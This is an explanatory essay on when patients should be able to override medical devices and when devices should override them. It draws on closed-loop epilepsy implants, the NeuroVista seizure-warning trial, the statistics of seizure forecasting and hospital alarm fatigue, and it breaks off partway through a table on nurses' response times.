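# When a patient should be able to override a medical device, and when the device should override the patient

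## What it means for a person or a device to have the final word

Many medical devices now measure something in the body, use an algorithm to choose a treatment, and deliver it automatically. Automated insulin pumps do this for diabetes, implanted defibrillators for dangerous heart rhythms, and some brain stimulators for epilepsy and Parkinson's disease. Other devices only warn, and a few withhold a dose the patient has requested. In every case a designer or a doctor has decided in advance, sometimes without much discussion, what happens when the person and the device conflict. Final control is the power to settle such a conflict. An override occurs when one party's decision takes effect against the other's. Either a person stops or changes what a device does, or a device refuses a person's instruction or acts against it.

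A woman with epilepsy is standing on a ladder when her brain implant detects a pattern of activity that has often come before her seizures. Its makers could have designed it to show a red light on her phone so that she can climb down, to send a pulse of current into her brain without telling her, or to ask her first and stimulate only if she agrees. She may have several minutes or a few seconds to respond, her phone may be in another room, and the pattern may be a false alarm.

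### How the loop works

An implant that stimulates a patient automatically is a closed-loop device: it measures the body and uses an algorithm to adjust treatment without a new instruction each time. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for manufacturers, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), divides such devices into a sensor, a control algorithm and an actuator, which delivers the treatment. The patient's body completes the loop by linking the actuator to the sensor.

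While the woman is on the ladder, electrodes record her brain activity. The algorithm compares the recording with a stored pattern or threshold and classifies it as safe or dangerous. If the algorithm classifies it as dangerous, the actuator sends a pulse. The loop then repeats with a new recording, which includes any effect of the pulse and determines whether another pulse follows.

The first step, sensing, is often the weak point because a sensor may not be able to measure what matters. The FDA gives the example of a machine that automatically adjusts a newborn's oxygen. The machine should control the oxygen level in the arterial blood, but continuous blood sampling may be impossible, so it has to rely on a pulse oximeter's reading from outside the body. Similarly, a seizure implant records electrical activity as a proxy for a seizure that has not happened yet.

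One implant of this kind, the RNS System, has been in use for years. Its maker, NeuroPace (2025), tells patients in the manual that the device stimulates when it detects activity that their doctor thinks could be the start of a seizure. It responds within milliseconds, according to NeuroPace's *Current Patients* page, and a patient whose settings are right should not notice the stimulation. A woman with this implant might come down from her ladder an hour later without knowing that anything had happened.

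A patient is out of the loop when a device works without telling or asking her, and in the loop when she learns of its reading and can act on it. A patient who is out of the loop may still have some control. NeuroPace supplies a magnet that lets patients temporarily stop stimulation, even though they aren't told about single pulses. A device could also announce every pulse without giving the patient any way to prevent one.

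Some patients would choose not to know when their device acts, and a device that follows that choice does not override them. In *Neural Implants and the TRICK to Autonomy*, Kiener and Douglas imagine Maya, a scientist whose dread of an announced seizure is nearly as disabling as the seizure. After long talks with her medical team, she switches her implant to a "Stealth Mode" that predicts and counters seizures without telling her. Kiener and Douglas distinguish knowing that a device is there and what it generally does from knowing each time it acts. They would ensure the general knowledge first, because a patient without it cannot refuse or end the treatment, and would report each action only where that helps the particular patient.

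### The question from 2016

The ladder example comes from Kellmeyer, Cochrane and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Closed-Loop Medical Devices on the Autonomy and Accountability*, which also uses the example of riding a bicycle. They reach the ladder example by comparing two kinds of autonomy. Personal autonomy, in their working definition, arises when a person experiences her actions as matching her motives, ideally in keeping with her lasting character and values. System autonomy is more limited. Like a thermostat, a stimulator that fires whenever activity crosses a fixed threshold has none. But if the algorithm learns from the patient's data, and its engineer can no longer predict exactly what it will do, they would say it has at least some.

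They worry that the patient's autonomy may shrink as the system's grows. They also see cases where the system increases the patient's autonomy, such as when a paralysed patient can spell out words only because an algorithm helps pick the letters. So the design of the loop matters. For epilepsy, they describe a choice between a silent device and a "traffic light" that shows the patient her current risk. They say that criteria for when people should be able to override devices, and when devices should override people, "remain to be developed".

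The woman who sees the traffic light decides more for herself, but she must also act on the warning herself by getting off the ladder. Kellmeyer and colleagues add that she may be answerable for what follows if she ignores a red light, whereas a patient whose device works silently has agreed to the implant but cannot fairly be held responsible for any one seizure.

The weight of that burden depends on how accurate the light is, which can be described with two measures. Sensitivity is the share of real events that the device catches. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are followed by, or reflect, a real event. Suppose the woman has ten seizures in three months and her device gives forty alarms, of which eight come before a seizure and thirty-two are false. Sensitivity is then 8 out of 10, or 80%, and positive predictive value is 8 out of 40, or 20%.

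Sensitivity and positive predictive value can move in opposite directions. If an engineer makes the device more cautious, it might catch nine of the ten seizures but give ninety alarms in total, which raises sensitivity to 90% and cuts positive predictive value to 10%. Positive predictive value also depends on how often the patient has seizures. If the original device caught four of another patient's five seizures in the same period and still gave thirty-two false alarms, its sensitivity would still be 80%, but only 4 of its 36 alarms, about 11%, would be correct.

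The argument that an informed patient takes on responsibility works best when the warning light is usually right. If only 20% of red lights are correct, a woman who climbs down for forty of them does so unnecessarily thirty-two times. If she stays up once and has a seizure, it is not obvious that she was careless.

### Four ways to divide control

An advisory device has the least authority, since it only warns or recommends and leaves the action to the person. A current example is Episeras, a non-invasive system that sounds an alarm when it detects an approaching seizure. *Intelligentes Mini-EEG kann vor epileptischen Anfällen warnen* (Deutsches Ärzteblatt, 2026) describes it as the first system of its kind approved as a medical device, and a randomised trial is under way. An implant that prompts the patient for permission before each pulse is similar, because it delivers no treatment if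 the patient does nothing.

In the next arrangement, a person has a veto, which means the device treats the patient unless that person stops it. A vagus nerve stimulator, for example, sends pulses to a nerve in the neck on a schedule set by the doctor. Its maker, LivaNova (2022), gives patients a magnet and tells them they can use it to stop stimulation that hurts, or when they plan to sing or give a speech. Kiener and Douglas imagine an epilepsy implant called NeuroGuard, with an app that reports each possible intervention and lets the patient block it.

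That kind of veto requires a delay between the device's announcement and its action. The RNS System responds in milliseconds, so a patient can use its magnet to suspend treatment for a while but not to refuse a single pulse.

Some devices act without giving the patient a veto. Kellmeyer and colleagues use the example of the implantable defibrillator, which shocks the heart out of a dangerous rhythm. The patient cannot refuse a given shock, but may still have a say over the device as a whole. *Who Controls the Medical Technology Placed in Our Bodies?* (Dudzinski, Krishnamurthy and Ford, 2025) discusses a hospice patient who wanted his defibrillator switched off.

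Finally, a device can block a patient's request. A hospital pain pump gives a dose of opioid when the patient presses a button, then does not respond to further presses for a set number of minutes, called the lockout. The patient starts the treatment, but the device has the final word on how much opioid they can receive.

These arrangements describe devices that act, or decline to act, on a person who has already made up her mind. Kiener and Douglas imagine a different case, in which a student, Alex, has an implant that responds to rising seizure risk by stimulating circuits linked to relaxation and fatigue. He feels a strong urge to stop studying and rest, and he rests because he wants to, so a log would record no override. Kiener and Douglas think the implant can serve his autonomy, since he cares about his health and might not have stopped otherwise, but they concede that some control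 over his actions has passed to the device. Judging how a device divides control therefore requires asking where the patient's wish came from as well as whether it prevailed.

### Who is overriding whom

Either the patient or the device can override the other. LivaNova, for example, says that the patient's magnet "overrides" the normal treatment schedule. A device overrides the patient when a pain pump ignores a press of the button, or when a defibrillator shocks someone who would have refused the shock.

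When a patient and a device conflict, the device is often carrying out a decision that a person made earlier. The vagus nerve stimulator returns to the doctor's schedule after a magnet-triggered dose ends, so a patient who uses the magnet is setting her judgement today against her doctor's at the last appointment. If Maya came to regret Stealth Mode halfway through a bad week, she would be opposing her own earlier decision. Kellmeyer and colleagues note a similar argument about engineers, that whoever decides how much freedom to build into an algorithm arguably remains responsible for it.

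Learning systems make it harder to trace who has the final word. Researchers at Freiburg University Hospital are developing AI to analyse long-term recordings from a stimulator with electrodes under the scalp. The German science news service idw reports in *Epilepsie* (2026) that the analysis is meant to help doctors tailor the settings. The head of the epilepsy centre, Andreas Schulze-Bonhage, also hopes that real-time analysis will give each patient the best stimulus for the seizure she is having. A doctor who adjusts the settings with the help of AI still chooses them, but if an algorithm picks the stimulus during a seizure, no human has chosen that particular stimulus.

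How much this changes depends on what the algorithm chooses. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, distinguishes choosing the means to a goal, choosing among goals within a given framework, and recognising a principle as one's own reason for acting. He thinks machines can do the first two but never the third. He also objects to the phrase "shared autonomy" for the spelling device, which he says merely assists. For deciding who can override whom, his distinction is more practical than asking whether an engineer can predict the algorithm. The strength of a pulse is a choice of means, which a patient can reasonably leave to a well-tested device. Whether an hour of singing is worth an hour without stimulation is a choice between goals, one that patients can make themselves with LivaNova's magnet.

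More than one person may have a claim to decide on the human side, too. According to LivaNova's *VNS Therapy™ Magnet* page, caregivers as well as patients can trigger an extra dose, and the FDA asks manufacturers to consider whether doctors, nurses, patients or other caregivers will operate a device. These people have different claims to decide. The patient has a claim because it is her body and her life. A carer decides on the patient's behalf, so the carer's claim depends on what the patient would want or, failing that, on what is good for her. A clinician's knowledge of the disease and the device is a reason to listen, but it does not give the clinician a right to impose treatment. In *When a Parent Overrules Their Child's Best Interests*, Pferdehirt (2026) examines the carer's position through the case of Jacob, who needs a baclofen pump (an implant that delivers a muscle relaxant to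 the spine), and asks how far respect for self-determination extends.

The patient's claim is strongest while she has decision-making capacity, which is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision when it must be made. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, explains in its case studies that patients with capacity may decide against medical advice even when their lives are at stake. Someone who holds false beliefs about what will happen without treatment may lack capacity, but disagreeing with the doctor is not enough to show this. Epilepsy makes timing difficult, since the woman on the ladder may have full capacity when the light turns red and none half a minute later.

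Clinical research has given little help with these questions. Haag, Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical gaps in closed-loop neurotechnology*, reviewed 66 clinical studies and found only one with a dedicated ethical assessment. Richter, writing ten years after Kellmeyer and colleagues, quotes their sentence about missing criteria and proposes his own rule. Under this rule, the device should intervene on its own when a decision must be made quickly and the patient has no time to inform herself, especially if her safety or other people's is at stake. She should be able to prevent or override the intervention when she can gather enough information and understands the consequences.

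In the ladder case, the rule lets the implant decide if the seizure is seconds away, and lets the woman decide if she has twenty minutes. The rule does not specify how much time is enough, or how often the device must be right before it may act alone.

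## How well seizures can be predicted, and what a warning is worth

How often a seizure device is right depends partly on the task it performs. *EEG-Based Seizure Prediction Approaches Within Clinically Relevant Pre-seizure Windows Using Scalp EEG* (Alasade, Gehani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes detection, prediction and forecasting. Detection identifies a seizure that is already under way or over. Prediction warns of a seizure within a defined interval before it starts. Forecasting estimates a longer period in which a seizure is more likely, like a chance of rain in a weather forecast. A detector can bring help after the woman on the ladder has fallen, but she needs a prediction or a forecast to climb down before the seizure.

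Seizure detectors are already on the market. Innolitics' *DEN140033* (2017) describes a US device that records muscle activity on the upper arm and alerts caregivers when the limb stiffens in a way that could indicate a convulsion. Innolitics also describes Nelli, another US detector, which investigators tested in 172 people against targets for sensitivity and false detections. The RNS System also works by detection, so it doesn't help the patient decide whether to avoid climbing that afternoon.

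### From brain recording to coloured light

NeuroVista, a company in Seattle, built a device similar to the traffic light that Kellmeyer and colleagues discuss, and tested it in patients between 2010 and 2012. DiLorenzo, Leyde and Kaplan, who helped develop the device, describe it in *Neural State Monitoring in the Treatment of Epilepsy* (2019). Surgeons placed 16 electrodes on the surface of the brain. A wire carried the signals to a transmitter under the skin of the chest, which sent them by radio to a handheld unit. The unit ran an algorithm that estimated the likelihood of a seizure, and lit a red light for high, white for intermediate or blue for low.

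The algorithm divided the recording into short intervals and reduced each one to a set of numbers called features. One feature might be the average strength of the signal at a single electrode, and another how closely the signals at two electrodes rise and fall together. NeuroVista's engineers tried more than 5,000 ways of calculating features, looking for features that changed before a seizure. They kept 288, which came from 16 channels, six filters and three kinds of analysis, and then chose the 16 that worked best for each patient.

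The researchers kept the number of features small because each patient has few recorded seizures to learn from. If a patient has five recorded seizures and an algorithm considers hundreds of features, some features will have changed before all five by coincidence, and an algorithm that relies on them is likely to miss the sixth.

A classifier then used the 16 numbers to estimate how likely a seizure was. It had to be trained on examples from each patient, so patients first lived with the implant without receiving any advice. This lasted until the patient had five seizures in a month that each followed at least eight hours without one. The company used patients' logs and audio to help mark the seizures in the recording, and trained the classifier to tell the time before a seizure from ordinary time. Cut-off points on the estimate determined which light came on.

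### Why sensitivity alone misleads

A warning light that is always on catches every seizure. One that comes on at random for 30% of the time catches about 30% of them, without using any information about the patient's brain. Any claim about sensitivity therefore needs to include the time in warning, which is the share of time that a warning is on.

Suppose random warnings start at an average rate of λ an hour and each keeps a warning light on for T hours. The light is off at a given moment only if no warning started in the previous T hours, which has a probability of e^(−λT). If the light is on for a share w of the time, then e^(−λT) = 1 − w. Because random warnings are independent of seizures, the chance that the light is on when a seizure starts is w. SciTeX's *Sensitivity vs Time-in-Warning*, the documentation for a software package, gives the same result as a first approximation. If a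 warning counts only when it comes some minimum time before the seizure, random warnings predict slightly less than a share w of seizures, and *Patient Specific Seizure Prediction System Using Hilbert Spectrum and Bayesian Networks Classifiers* gives the formula for that case.

Snyder and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2008 while working on NeuroVista's system. As DiLorenzo and colleagues describe it, they take the device's sensitivity and subtract the sensitivity of a chance predictor with the same time in warning:

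improvement over chance = sensitivity − sensitivity of a random light with equal time in warning

A device that catches 70% of seizures with its warning light on 30% of the time beats chance by about 40 points, because a light turned on at random for the same amount of time would catch about 30%. A device that catches 85% with its light on 75% of the time beats chance by about 10 points, despite its higher sensitivity. *Forecasting Seizures in Dogs with Naturally Occurring Epilepsy* uses this equal-time comparison to test an algorithm on long recordings from three dogs.

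In 2005 one group reported that it could predict 92.3% of seizures in two patients about 91 minutes ahead, with one false warning every 8.27 hours. DiLorenzo and colleagues say that nobody reproduced the result, and that before NeuroVista no group had definitively shown that an algorithm could predict seizures better than chance.

### The first trial in people

Surgeons at three hospitals in Melbourne implanted the system in 15 adults who reported two to twelve seizures a month that drugs had failed to control. According to *The Dynamics of the Epileptic Brain Reveal Long-Memory Processes*, the investigators looked for people independent enough to use the warnings in daily life. Two others enrolled but chose different treatments before surgery.

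Fourteen of the 15 patients finished the training phase. The other asked to have the device removed because it had shifted and a wire under the skin was pulling. A patient could see the red light only if the algorithm predicted more than 65% of that patient's recorded seizures and did better than chance. The blue light had its own test against chance. The algorithms passed for 11 patients. The other three had undergone brain surgery but never saw the lights, although one patient's recordings revealed a malformation that surgeons later removed successfully.

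Ten patients reached the assessment after four months of live advice. DiLorenzo and colleagues give the figure as eight in one passage and ten in another, but their patient-by-patient results list ten. Kiral-Kornek, Roy and colleagues, who reanalysed the recordings in *Epileptic Seizure Prediction Using Big Data and Deep Learning* (2017), also count ten. The eight is probably the number of patients for whom the warnings beat chance, which HealthDay reports as eight.

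In live use, the red light warned of an average of 66% of each patient's clinically confirmed seizures and was on for 23% of the time. That average gives a patient with three seizures the same weight as a patient with 109. When all the patients' seizures are pooled, the light warned of about 53%. For six of the ten patients, the algorithm warned of less than 65% of seizures in live use, although it had exceeded 65% on their recordings, which is a good reason to distrust any figure that comes from recordings alone.

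Results varied widely between patients. The red light caught every seizure in two of them, but each had only three. For one, the light was red 3% of the time, and a light that turned red at random equally often would catch all three seizures about once in 37,000 attempts. For the other, it was red 31% of the time, and a random light would catch all three in about 3% of attempts (0.31 × 0.31 × 0.31). At the other extreme, a 51-year-old woman had 49 seizures, of which the red light caught 18%. Her hourly seizure rate was slightly lower under red than under white.

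Warnings came an average of 114 minutes before the seizure but ranged from 5 to 960 minutes, so a designer who planned around the average would often be wrong. One patient had three warnings in 19 days, which came about 15, 6 and 30 minutes ahead. Richter's rule depends on whether the patient has time to inform herself and decide, so the same device could let her decide after one warning and override her after another later that day.

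The investigators enabled the blue light, which signals low risk, in five patients. Its advice was right 98% of the time in one and 100% in the other four. But seizures are rare enough that low-risk advice is usually right, so these figures also need to be compared with chance. One man had a blue light for only 7% of the time and had 13 seizures, none of them under blue. A light that came on at random for the same amount of time would have had about a 39% chance of avoiding all 13. The evidence is much stronger for the woman whose red light failed, because her blue light was on for nearly half the time and was right 98% of the time. Her recordings could therefore be used to identify when she was fairly safe, though not when she was in danger.

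The implant also did harm. HealthDay reports eleven device-related adverse events, and over the first year four were serious: a device that moved, fluid around a wound, an infection and a reaction at the implant site. Surgeons draining the infection damaged a lead, which ended that patient's participation. The investigators found no significant change in anxiety, depression, seizure severity or quality of life after four months of advice, though ten patients are too few to rule out a modest benefit. The registry entry, NeuroVista's *Seizure Advisory System Feasibility Study*, describes a single-arm trial without blinding, so even a clear improvement would have been hard to attribute to the advisory lights.

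Many of the algorithms needed retraining about every four months. Kiral-Kornek and colleagues retrained theirs after each month of data and discarded older recordings, because the brain signals changed over time. A patient who learned to trust the warning light in March may be relying on a different algorithm by August, so the accuracy she was told about may no longer hold.

### How many red lights came before a seizure

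DiLorenzo and colleagues show two unbroken stretches of advice in which a red light preceded every seizure (100% sensitivity). In the first, which lasted 14 days, the patient had six red warnings and two seizures, a positive predictive value of 33%. In the second, which lasted 19 days, there were eight red warnings and three seizures, a positive predictive value of about 38%. Even in these favourable examples, nine of the 14 warnings, or nearly two in three, were not followed by a seizure.

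Whether the nine warnings without a seizure were mistakes depends on what the red light means. They were false if it predicts that a seizure will happen, but they may have been correct if it forecasts a risk, just as a 40% chance of rain may be correct on a dry day. Checking a forecast means seeing whether seizures follow about 40% of the periods given a 40% risk, which takes far more than five seizures. The distinction changes what the patient should expect from the device, but she still climbs down fourteen times for five seizures.

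She could have fewer interruptions if she accepted more missed seizures. NeuroVista's algorithm fixed this trade-off once the design phase was over. Kiral-Kornek and colleagues made it adjustable. They trained a deep neural network (a layered program that learns its own features from examples) on the trial's recordings, then added a stage that accumulates recent signs of danger and lets the total drain away, so that an alarm starts only when several signs come close together. Changing one setting shifts the balance between catching seizures and limiting the time in warning. They demonstrated it on the recordings of the woman whose original red light had failed:

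| Setting | Seizures caught | Time in warning | Improvement over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 83.1% | 42.6% | 40.5 points |
| More sensitive | 91.8% | 55.2% | 36.5 points |
| Less time in warning | 50.6% | 19.3% | 31.2 points |

Moving from the balanced to the more sensitive setting would catch about nine more seizures in every hundred but add three hours of red light a day. Moving from the balanced to the less sensitive setting would cut red light by more than five hours a day but miss about a third of the seizures that the balanced setting catches. The balanced setting has the best score against chance, but that is no reason for her to prefer it. She might want high sensitivity on a day when she is working on a roof, and less red light on a day at home.

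Whoever controls this setting decides how often the patient is warned. Kiral-Kornek and colleagues would let either the patient or the clinician change it, while a physician sets the threshold on the arm-worn detector that Innolitics describes. A patient who is free to ignore a warning but can't change how easily it is triggered has less control than she appears to have.

### The patient's own record

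To count prediction errors, researchers need a reliable record of when seizures happened, and patients' diaries turned out to be unreliable. DiLorenzo and colleagues divided the monthly seizure rate each patient reported on joining the trial by the rate the implant later recorded. The ratio ranged from 0.06 to 13.51. The patient with the lowest ratio reported 7 seizures a month, but her implant recorded about 127. She was having 10 to 20 a night in her sleep, which her doctors thought explained her daytime drowsiness. The patient with the highest ratio reported 5 a month, but his implant recorded 0.37. Some of his seizures were psychogenic, meaning they resembled epileptic seizures but had a psychological cause.

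Of the 13 patients with a ratio, nine had reported too few seizures and four too many. The periods differ, so part of each gap may reflect a real change in seizure frequency, but a difference of more than tenfold is hard to explain that way. A patient who sleeps through most of her seizures would think many correct warnings were false. When she disagrees with the device's record, her memory isn't enough to show which is right, although she still knows best which seizures trouble her and how much a warning disrupts her day.

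### Where forecasting stands in 2025 and 2026

Most published results still come from stored recordings. A careful way to use them is the pseudo-prospective test, which plays a recording back in order and hides later data from the forecast. Small lapses in hiding that data can inflate the result. In *Seizure forecasting by tracking cortical response to electrical stimulation*, Laiou, Kraljevic and colleagues (2025) sent pairs of pulses into the brains of eight patients every five minutes for about a day and used the response to estimate risk. Improvement over chance averaged 74 points, compared with 54 for recordings without stimulation. However, each patient's data was scaled by averages that included later hours, which a working device would not have. In the five patients whose data could be scaled using only the first two hours, the averages were 59 with stimulation and 34 without. The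 analysis also included only one seizure per patient.

Hardware can also lower performance. When Kiral-Kornek and colleagues moved one patient's algorithm from a large computer to a low-power chip suited to a wearable device, sensitivity barely changed, but the share of time spent in warning rose from 21% to 32%.

In *Multiscale predictive modeling robustly improves the accuracy of pseudo-prospective seizure forecasting*, Acharya, Conrad and colleagues (2025) judge that on continuous recordings all existing algorithms miss too many seizures, spend too long in warning, or both. They added models of how brain features and estimated risk change over tens of minutes, and improved a combined measure of sensitivity and time in warning by an average of 51%. They tested this on five patients and reported whichever variant scored best on each patient's test data, so the gain in a new patient would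 probably be smaller. The evidence from scalp electrodes is no stronger. Alasade and colleagues found 17 studies that met their review's criteria, 13 of which used the same public dataset. Few of the studies tested an algorithm on outside data, and they reported false alarms so inconsistently that the reviewers could not pool the results.

Less invasive recorders have made more encouraging progress. *Seizure forecasting using minimally invasive ultra-long-term subcutaneous electroencephalography* reports that forecasts from electrodes under the skin were better than chance in three to five of six patients, depending on the algorithm. Sensitivity ranged from 64% to 80% and time in warning from 11% to 44%, which is close to what NeuroVista achieved with electrodes on the brain. *Seizure Forecasting and Detection with Wearable Devices and Subcutaneous EEG* reports forecasts better than chance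 in five of six patients with a recorder under the scalp, and in six patients with a wristband. In *Forecasting epileptic seizures with wearable devices*, researchers followed 11 people for an average of 337 days using heart rate and step counts, and their hybrid models outperformed older ones. Any of these recorders would be far easier to live with than NeuroVista's implant, but the groups are very small, and it is easy to do better than a warning light that comes on at random.

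In *Rigorous evaluation of five models for e-diary-only seizure forecasting*, Chang, Moss and colleagues (2026) compared five models that used only electronic diaries with a harder benchmark, the "Napkin method." This method uses the patient's average seizure rate over the past 90 days as the forecast for tomorrow, which is simple enough to calculate by hand. They tested the models on past records from 1,101 people and on 36 people whose diaries staff checked every week. No model outperformed the Napkin method across all measures and seizure rates.

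Stirling and colleagues, whose group had supplied the code for one of the models, replied with their own data. In 808 diary users, their model scored 0.58 for daily forecasts and the Napkin method scored 0.50, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The critics answer in *Deployable seizure forecasting requires clinically meaningful performance* (Chang, Moss and colleagues, 2026) that a difference can be statistically significant and still make no practical difference to a patient. Their argument is the stronger one for forecasts based on diaries. Their result doesn't show that brain recordings are equally uninformative, but it suggests that forecasts based on those recordings should also have to beat the Napkin method.

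Some patients can predict their own seizures to a limited extent. MDedge's *How seizure prediction may benefit patients with epilepsy* describes a 2007 study in which Sheryl Haut and colleagues asked 74 people to rate their risk of a seizure in the next 24 hours. About 20% of them did better than chance. When people in that group thought a seizure extremely likely, one followed about 37% of the time, compared with about 10% when they thought it extremely unlikely.

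Few systems have reached patients. Karoly, Stirling and colleagues conclude in *Seizure forecasting* (2026) that forecasts meant for patients are still rarely tested prospectively in the real world or approved by regulators. Episeras, the approved seizure alarm, is an exception. Daniel Goldenholz, who worked with Chang on both papers, said in VJNeurology's *Developing an accurate seizure forecasting tool* (2025) that no method had yet been shown to predict seizures with high accuracy.

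### What such accuracy can support

Karoly and colleagues argue that a forecast can't be judged apart from its use. For example, a patient might have three seizures in a 30-day month and use a device that performs at the average Kiral-Kornek and colleagues report, catching 69% of seizures with its red warning light on 27% of the time. The light is on for about 194 hours, during which about two of the seizures occur, or one every 94 hours. The other 526 hours contain about one seizure, or one every 565 hours. A seizure is therefore about six times as likely in an hour with the light on as in an hour with it off, but the chance of one in that hour is still only about 1%.

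For the woman on the ladder, a sixfold increase in risk is a good reason to come down. She loses a few minutes if the warning is false and may avoid a serious fall if it is true, so even the accuracy of 2012 would be enough. Climbing because the light isn't red is riskier, since about a third of her seizures come without a warning. DiLorenzo and colleagues suggest that a blue light might let patients walk outside or perhaps swim. Karoly and colleagues list misplaced reliance on low-risk advice among their ethical concerns. A single error could drown a swimmer, and results from five people do not justify advising patients that it is safe to swim.

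Taking a drug at each red light requires a better forecast. DiLorenzo and colleagues point out that 114 minutes is ample time even for a tablet, and some trial patients did take medication when their light changed, according to Neurology Reviews' *Implantable Seizure Advisory System Has Strong Early Results* (2012). Six red lights in 14 days would mean six doses for two seizures. *The FORESITE Study* describes a plan to time a sedating anti-seizure drug by forecast, and gives the drug's half-life as 49.2 hours. A patient who took it at every red light, about once every 56 hours, would still have nearly half of each dose in her body when she took the next. She would be close to continuous treatment, which the forecast was supposed to avoid.

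The FORESITE researchers forecast risk over days instead of hours. In stored recordings from seven patients, their models predicted over 80% of seizures for four of them, with false alarms on fewer than half of days. Mayo Clinic's *Optimizing Therapy in Epilepsy Using Seizure Forecasts Via EEG and Wearables*, a registered trial of 12 people with a start date in January 2026, is designed to test whether treatment guided by forecasts is safe and feasible. False alarms are hard to count in such a trial, because when a drug prevents a predicted seizure, the correct warning looks like a false alarm. Drugs can also interfere with the forecast itself. NeuroVista's engineers had to leave out some features that became less informative as drug levels rose.

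*EEG epilepsy seizure prediction* suggests that automatic stimulation can tolerate more false alarms, provided that the patient doesn't feel the pulses and they do her no harm. An unnecessary pulse then matters much less than an unnecessary dose or a cancelled outing. A stimulator that makes its user tired, like the one Kiener and Douglas imagine for Alex, loses this advantage. Existing evidence also limits who can rely on such a device. NeuroPace's *RNS System Clinical Summary* (2021) says that the system has been shown to be safe and effective in adults who average three or more disabling seizures a month, but that nobody has evaluated it in people with fewer.

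A device that stopped a patient from driving whenever its light was red would need the strongest evidence, because it would override her on the basis of a forecast. For the patient in the calculation, it would block driving more than a quarter of the time, yet about one in three of her seizures would still occur when she was allowed to drive. When the light isn't red, her hourly risk is a little under half of her overall average, so a driver who was unsafe before would very likely still be unsafe. Chang and colleagues fear that patients who mistake a statistically significant forecast for an accurate one will have more crashes.

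Such a ban would make more sense for someone whose seizures are rare enough that she can otherwise drive, but the algorithms have the least data to learn from in such patients. In the reanalysis by Kiral-Kornek and colleagues, the patient with the fewest seizures had about one every seven weeks. Their network initially had four seizures to learn from and predicted 42% of the rest.

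## How people respond to alarms that are mostly false

People who find that most alarms need no action tend to answer them more slowly, and some stop answering. This is called alarm fatigue. It can develop in a woman who climbs down from her ladder for fourteen red lights but has only five seizures, in a nurse who hears heart monitors all day, or in a parent who keeps getting up for an alarm on a child's arm. Alarm fatigue matters for dividing control between patient and device because an advisory device protects a patient only if someone acts on its warnings. When people stop acting on them, that can also look like a good reason to let the device act alone.

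### Why a more sensitive device can protect people less

Suppose a monitor checks a patient once a minute and wrongly sounds an alarm in one out of every 1,000 quiet minutes. If the patient has one real emergency every ten days, the monitor makes 14,400 checks in that time and gives about 14 false alarms for one real one, even though it is right in 99.9% of quiet minutes. Lowering the threshold to catch more emergencies usually increases the share of alarms that are false, because quiet minutes far outnumber dangerous ones.

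Bonafide, Lin and colleagues report in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* that, in psychology experiments, people exposed to many false alarms quickly learn to ignore them or respond more slowly. In 1995, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton described one such pattern as probability matching, in which people answer roughly the share of alarms they expect to be true. This is usually a poor strategy. The woman should climb down every time if a 10% chance of a seizure justifies it, and never if it doesn't.

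Her protection depends on her own behaviour as well as on the device:

seizures acted on = seizures × sensitivity × share of correct alarms she answers

In the earlier example, she had ten seizures and her device gave forty alarms, eight of them correct. If she answers 80% of alarms, she acts before 6.4 seizures on average. The more cautious setting gave ninety alarms, nine of them correct. If the extra alarms tire her and she answers only 60%, she acts before 5.4 seizures, so she is less safe even though sensitivity has risen from 80% to 90%. She would have to answer more than 71% of alarms for the new setting to make her safer. With strict probability matching, she would answer only 20% of alarms at the old setting and 10% at the new one, and would act before 1.6 and 0.9 seizures respectively.

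This calculation assumes that she can't tell a correct alarm from a false one and so ignores both equally often. That is reasonable for someone whose only evidence is a coloured light. But a nurse can look at the patient, remember the last ten alarms and guess which ones matter, and much of the disagreement about alarm fatigue in hospitals is about how good those guesses are.

### How many hospital alarms need action

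Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). The monitors generated 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes. Nurse scientists examined 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8% of them false. Ordinary movements such as brushing teeth can produce a signal that resembles a dangerous rhythm.

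Many correct alarms also needed no treatment. The monitors gave 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be fatal, and 502 were correct. Of the correct alarms, 334 came from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of the other 168 episodes lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines call for drug treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. Excluding that patient's 334 alarms, a nurse who responded to every ventricular tachycardia alarm would have found one of these emergencies in about every 300 alarms.

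Estimates of the share of alarms that need action vary widely across other hospitals. In *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, Paine, Goel and colleagues reported estimates of under 1% to 26% in adult intensive care, 20% to 36% on adult wards, and 1% on the one children's ward in the review. Researchers monitored different signals in different patients, and some relied on a nurse to count alarms while caring for patients.

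Studies also differ in what they count. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* summarises an older study in which staff in a children's intensive care unit sorted 2,176 alarms from one week. They called 68% false, attributed 26% to staff handling the patient or equipment, and found that about 5% led to a change in treatment. The same results could therefore be reported as "68% false" or "about 95% unimportant".

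Some definitions of an actionable alarm can hide the most serious failures. Bonafide and colleagues count an alarm as actionable if it led to treatment or a bedside consultation, or if it should have but staff missed or misread it. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets That Enhances Alarms* (Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues, 2025) describes a method used at the Charité hospital in Berlin that searches patient records for a treatment soon after the alarm. This makes it practical to classify millions of alarms, but the method would classify an alarm for an emergency that everyone missed as one that needed no action.

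A few patients can also account for a large share of the alarms. In San Francisco, one person produced 45% of the rhythm alarms that the nurse scientists examined. Another had a persistent irregular heartbeat at 130 to 135 beats a minute, just above the alarm limit of 130. Nobody had adjusted the limit, and the patient set off an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days.

### What happens to response times

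To find out whether needless alarms slow nurses down, Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 patients at a children's hospital. They timed how long a nurse took to enter the room, or look in through a window or door, after an alarm that could signal a life-threatening problem. They compared these times with the number of needless alarms for the same patient in the previous two hours.

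| Setting | Needless alarms in previous two hours | Alarms timed | Half answered within | 90% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min |
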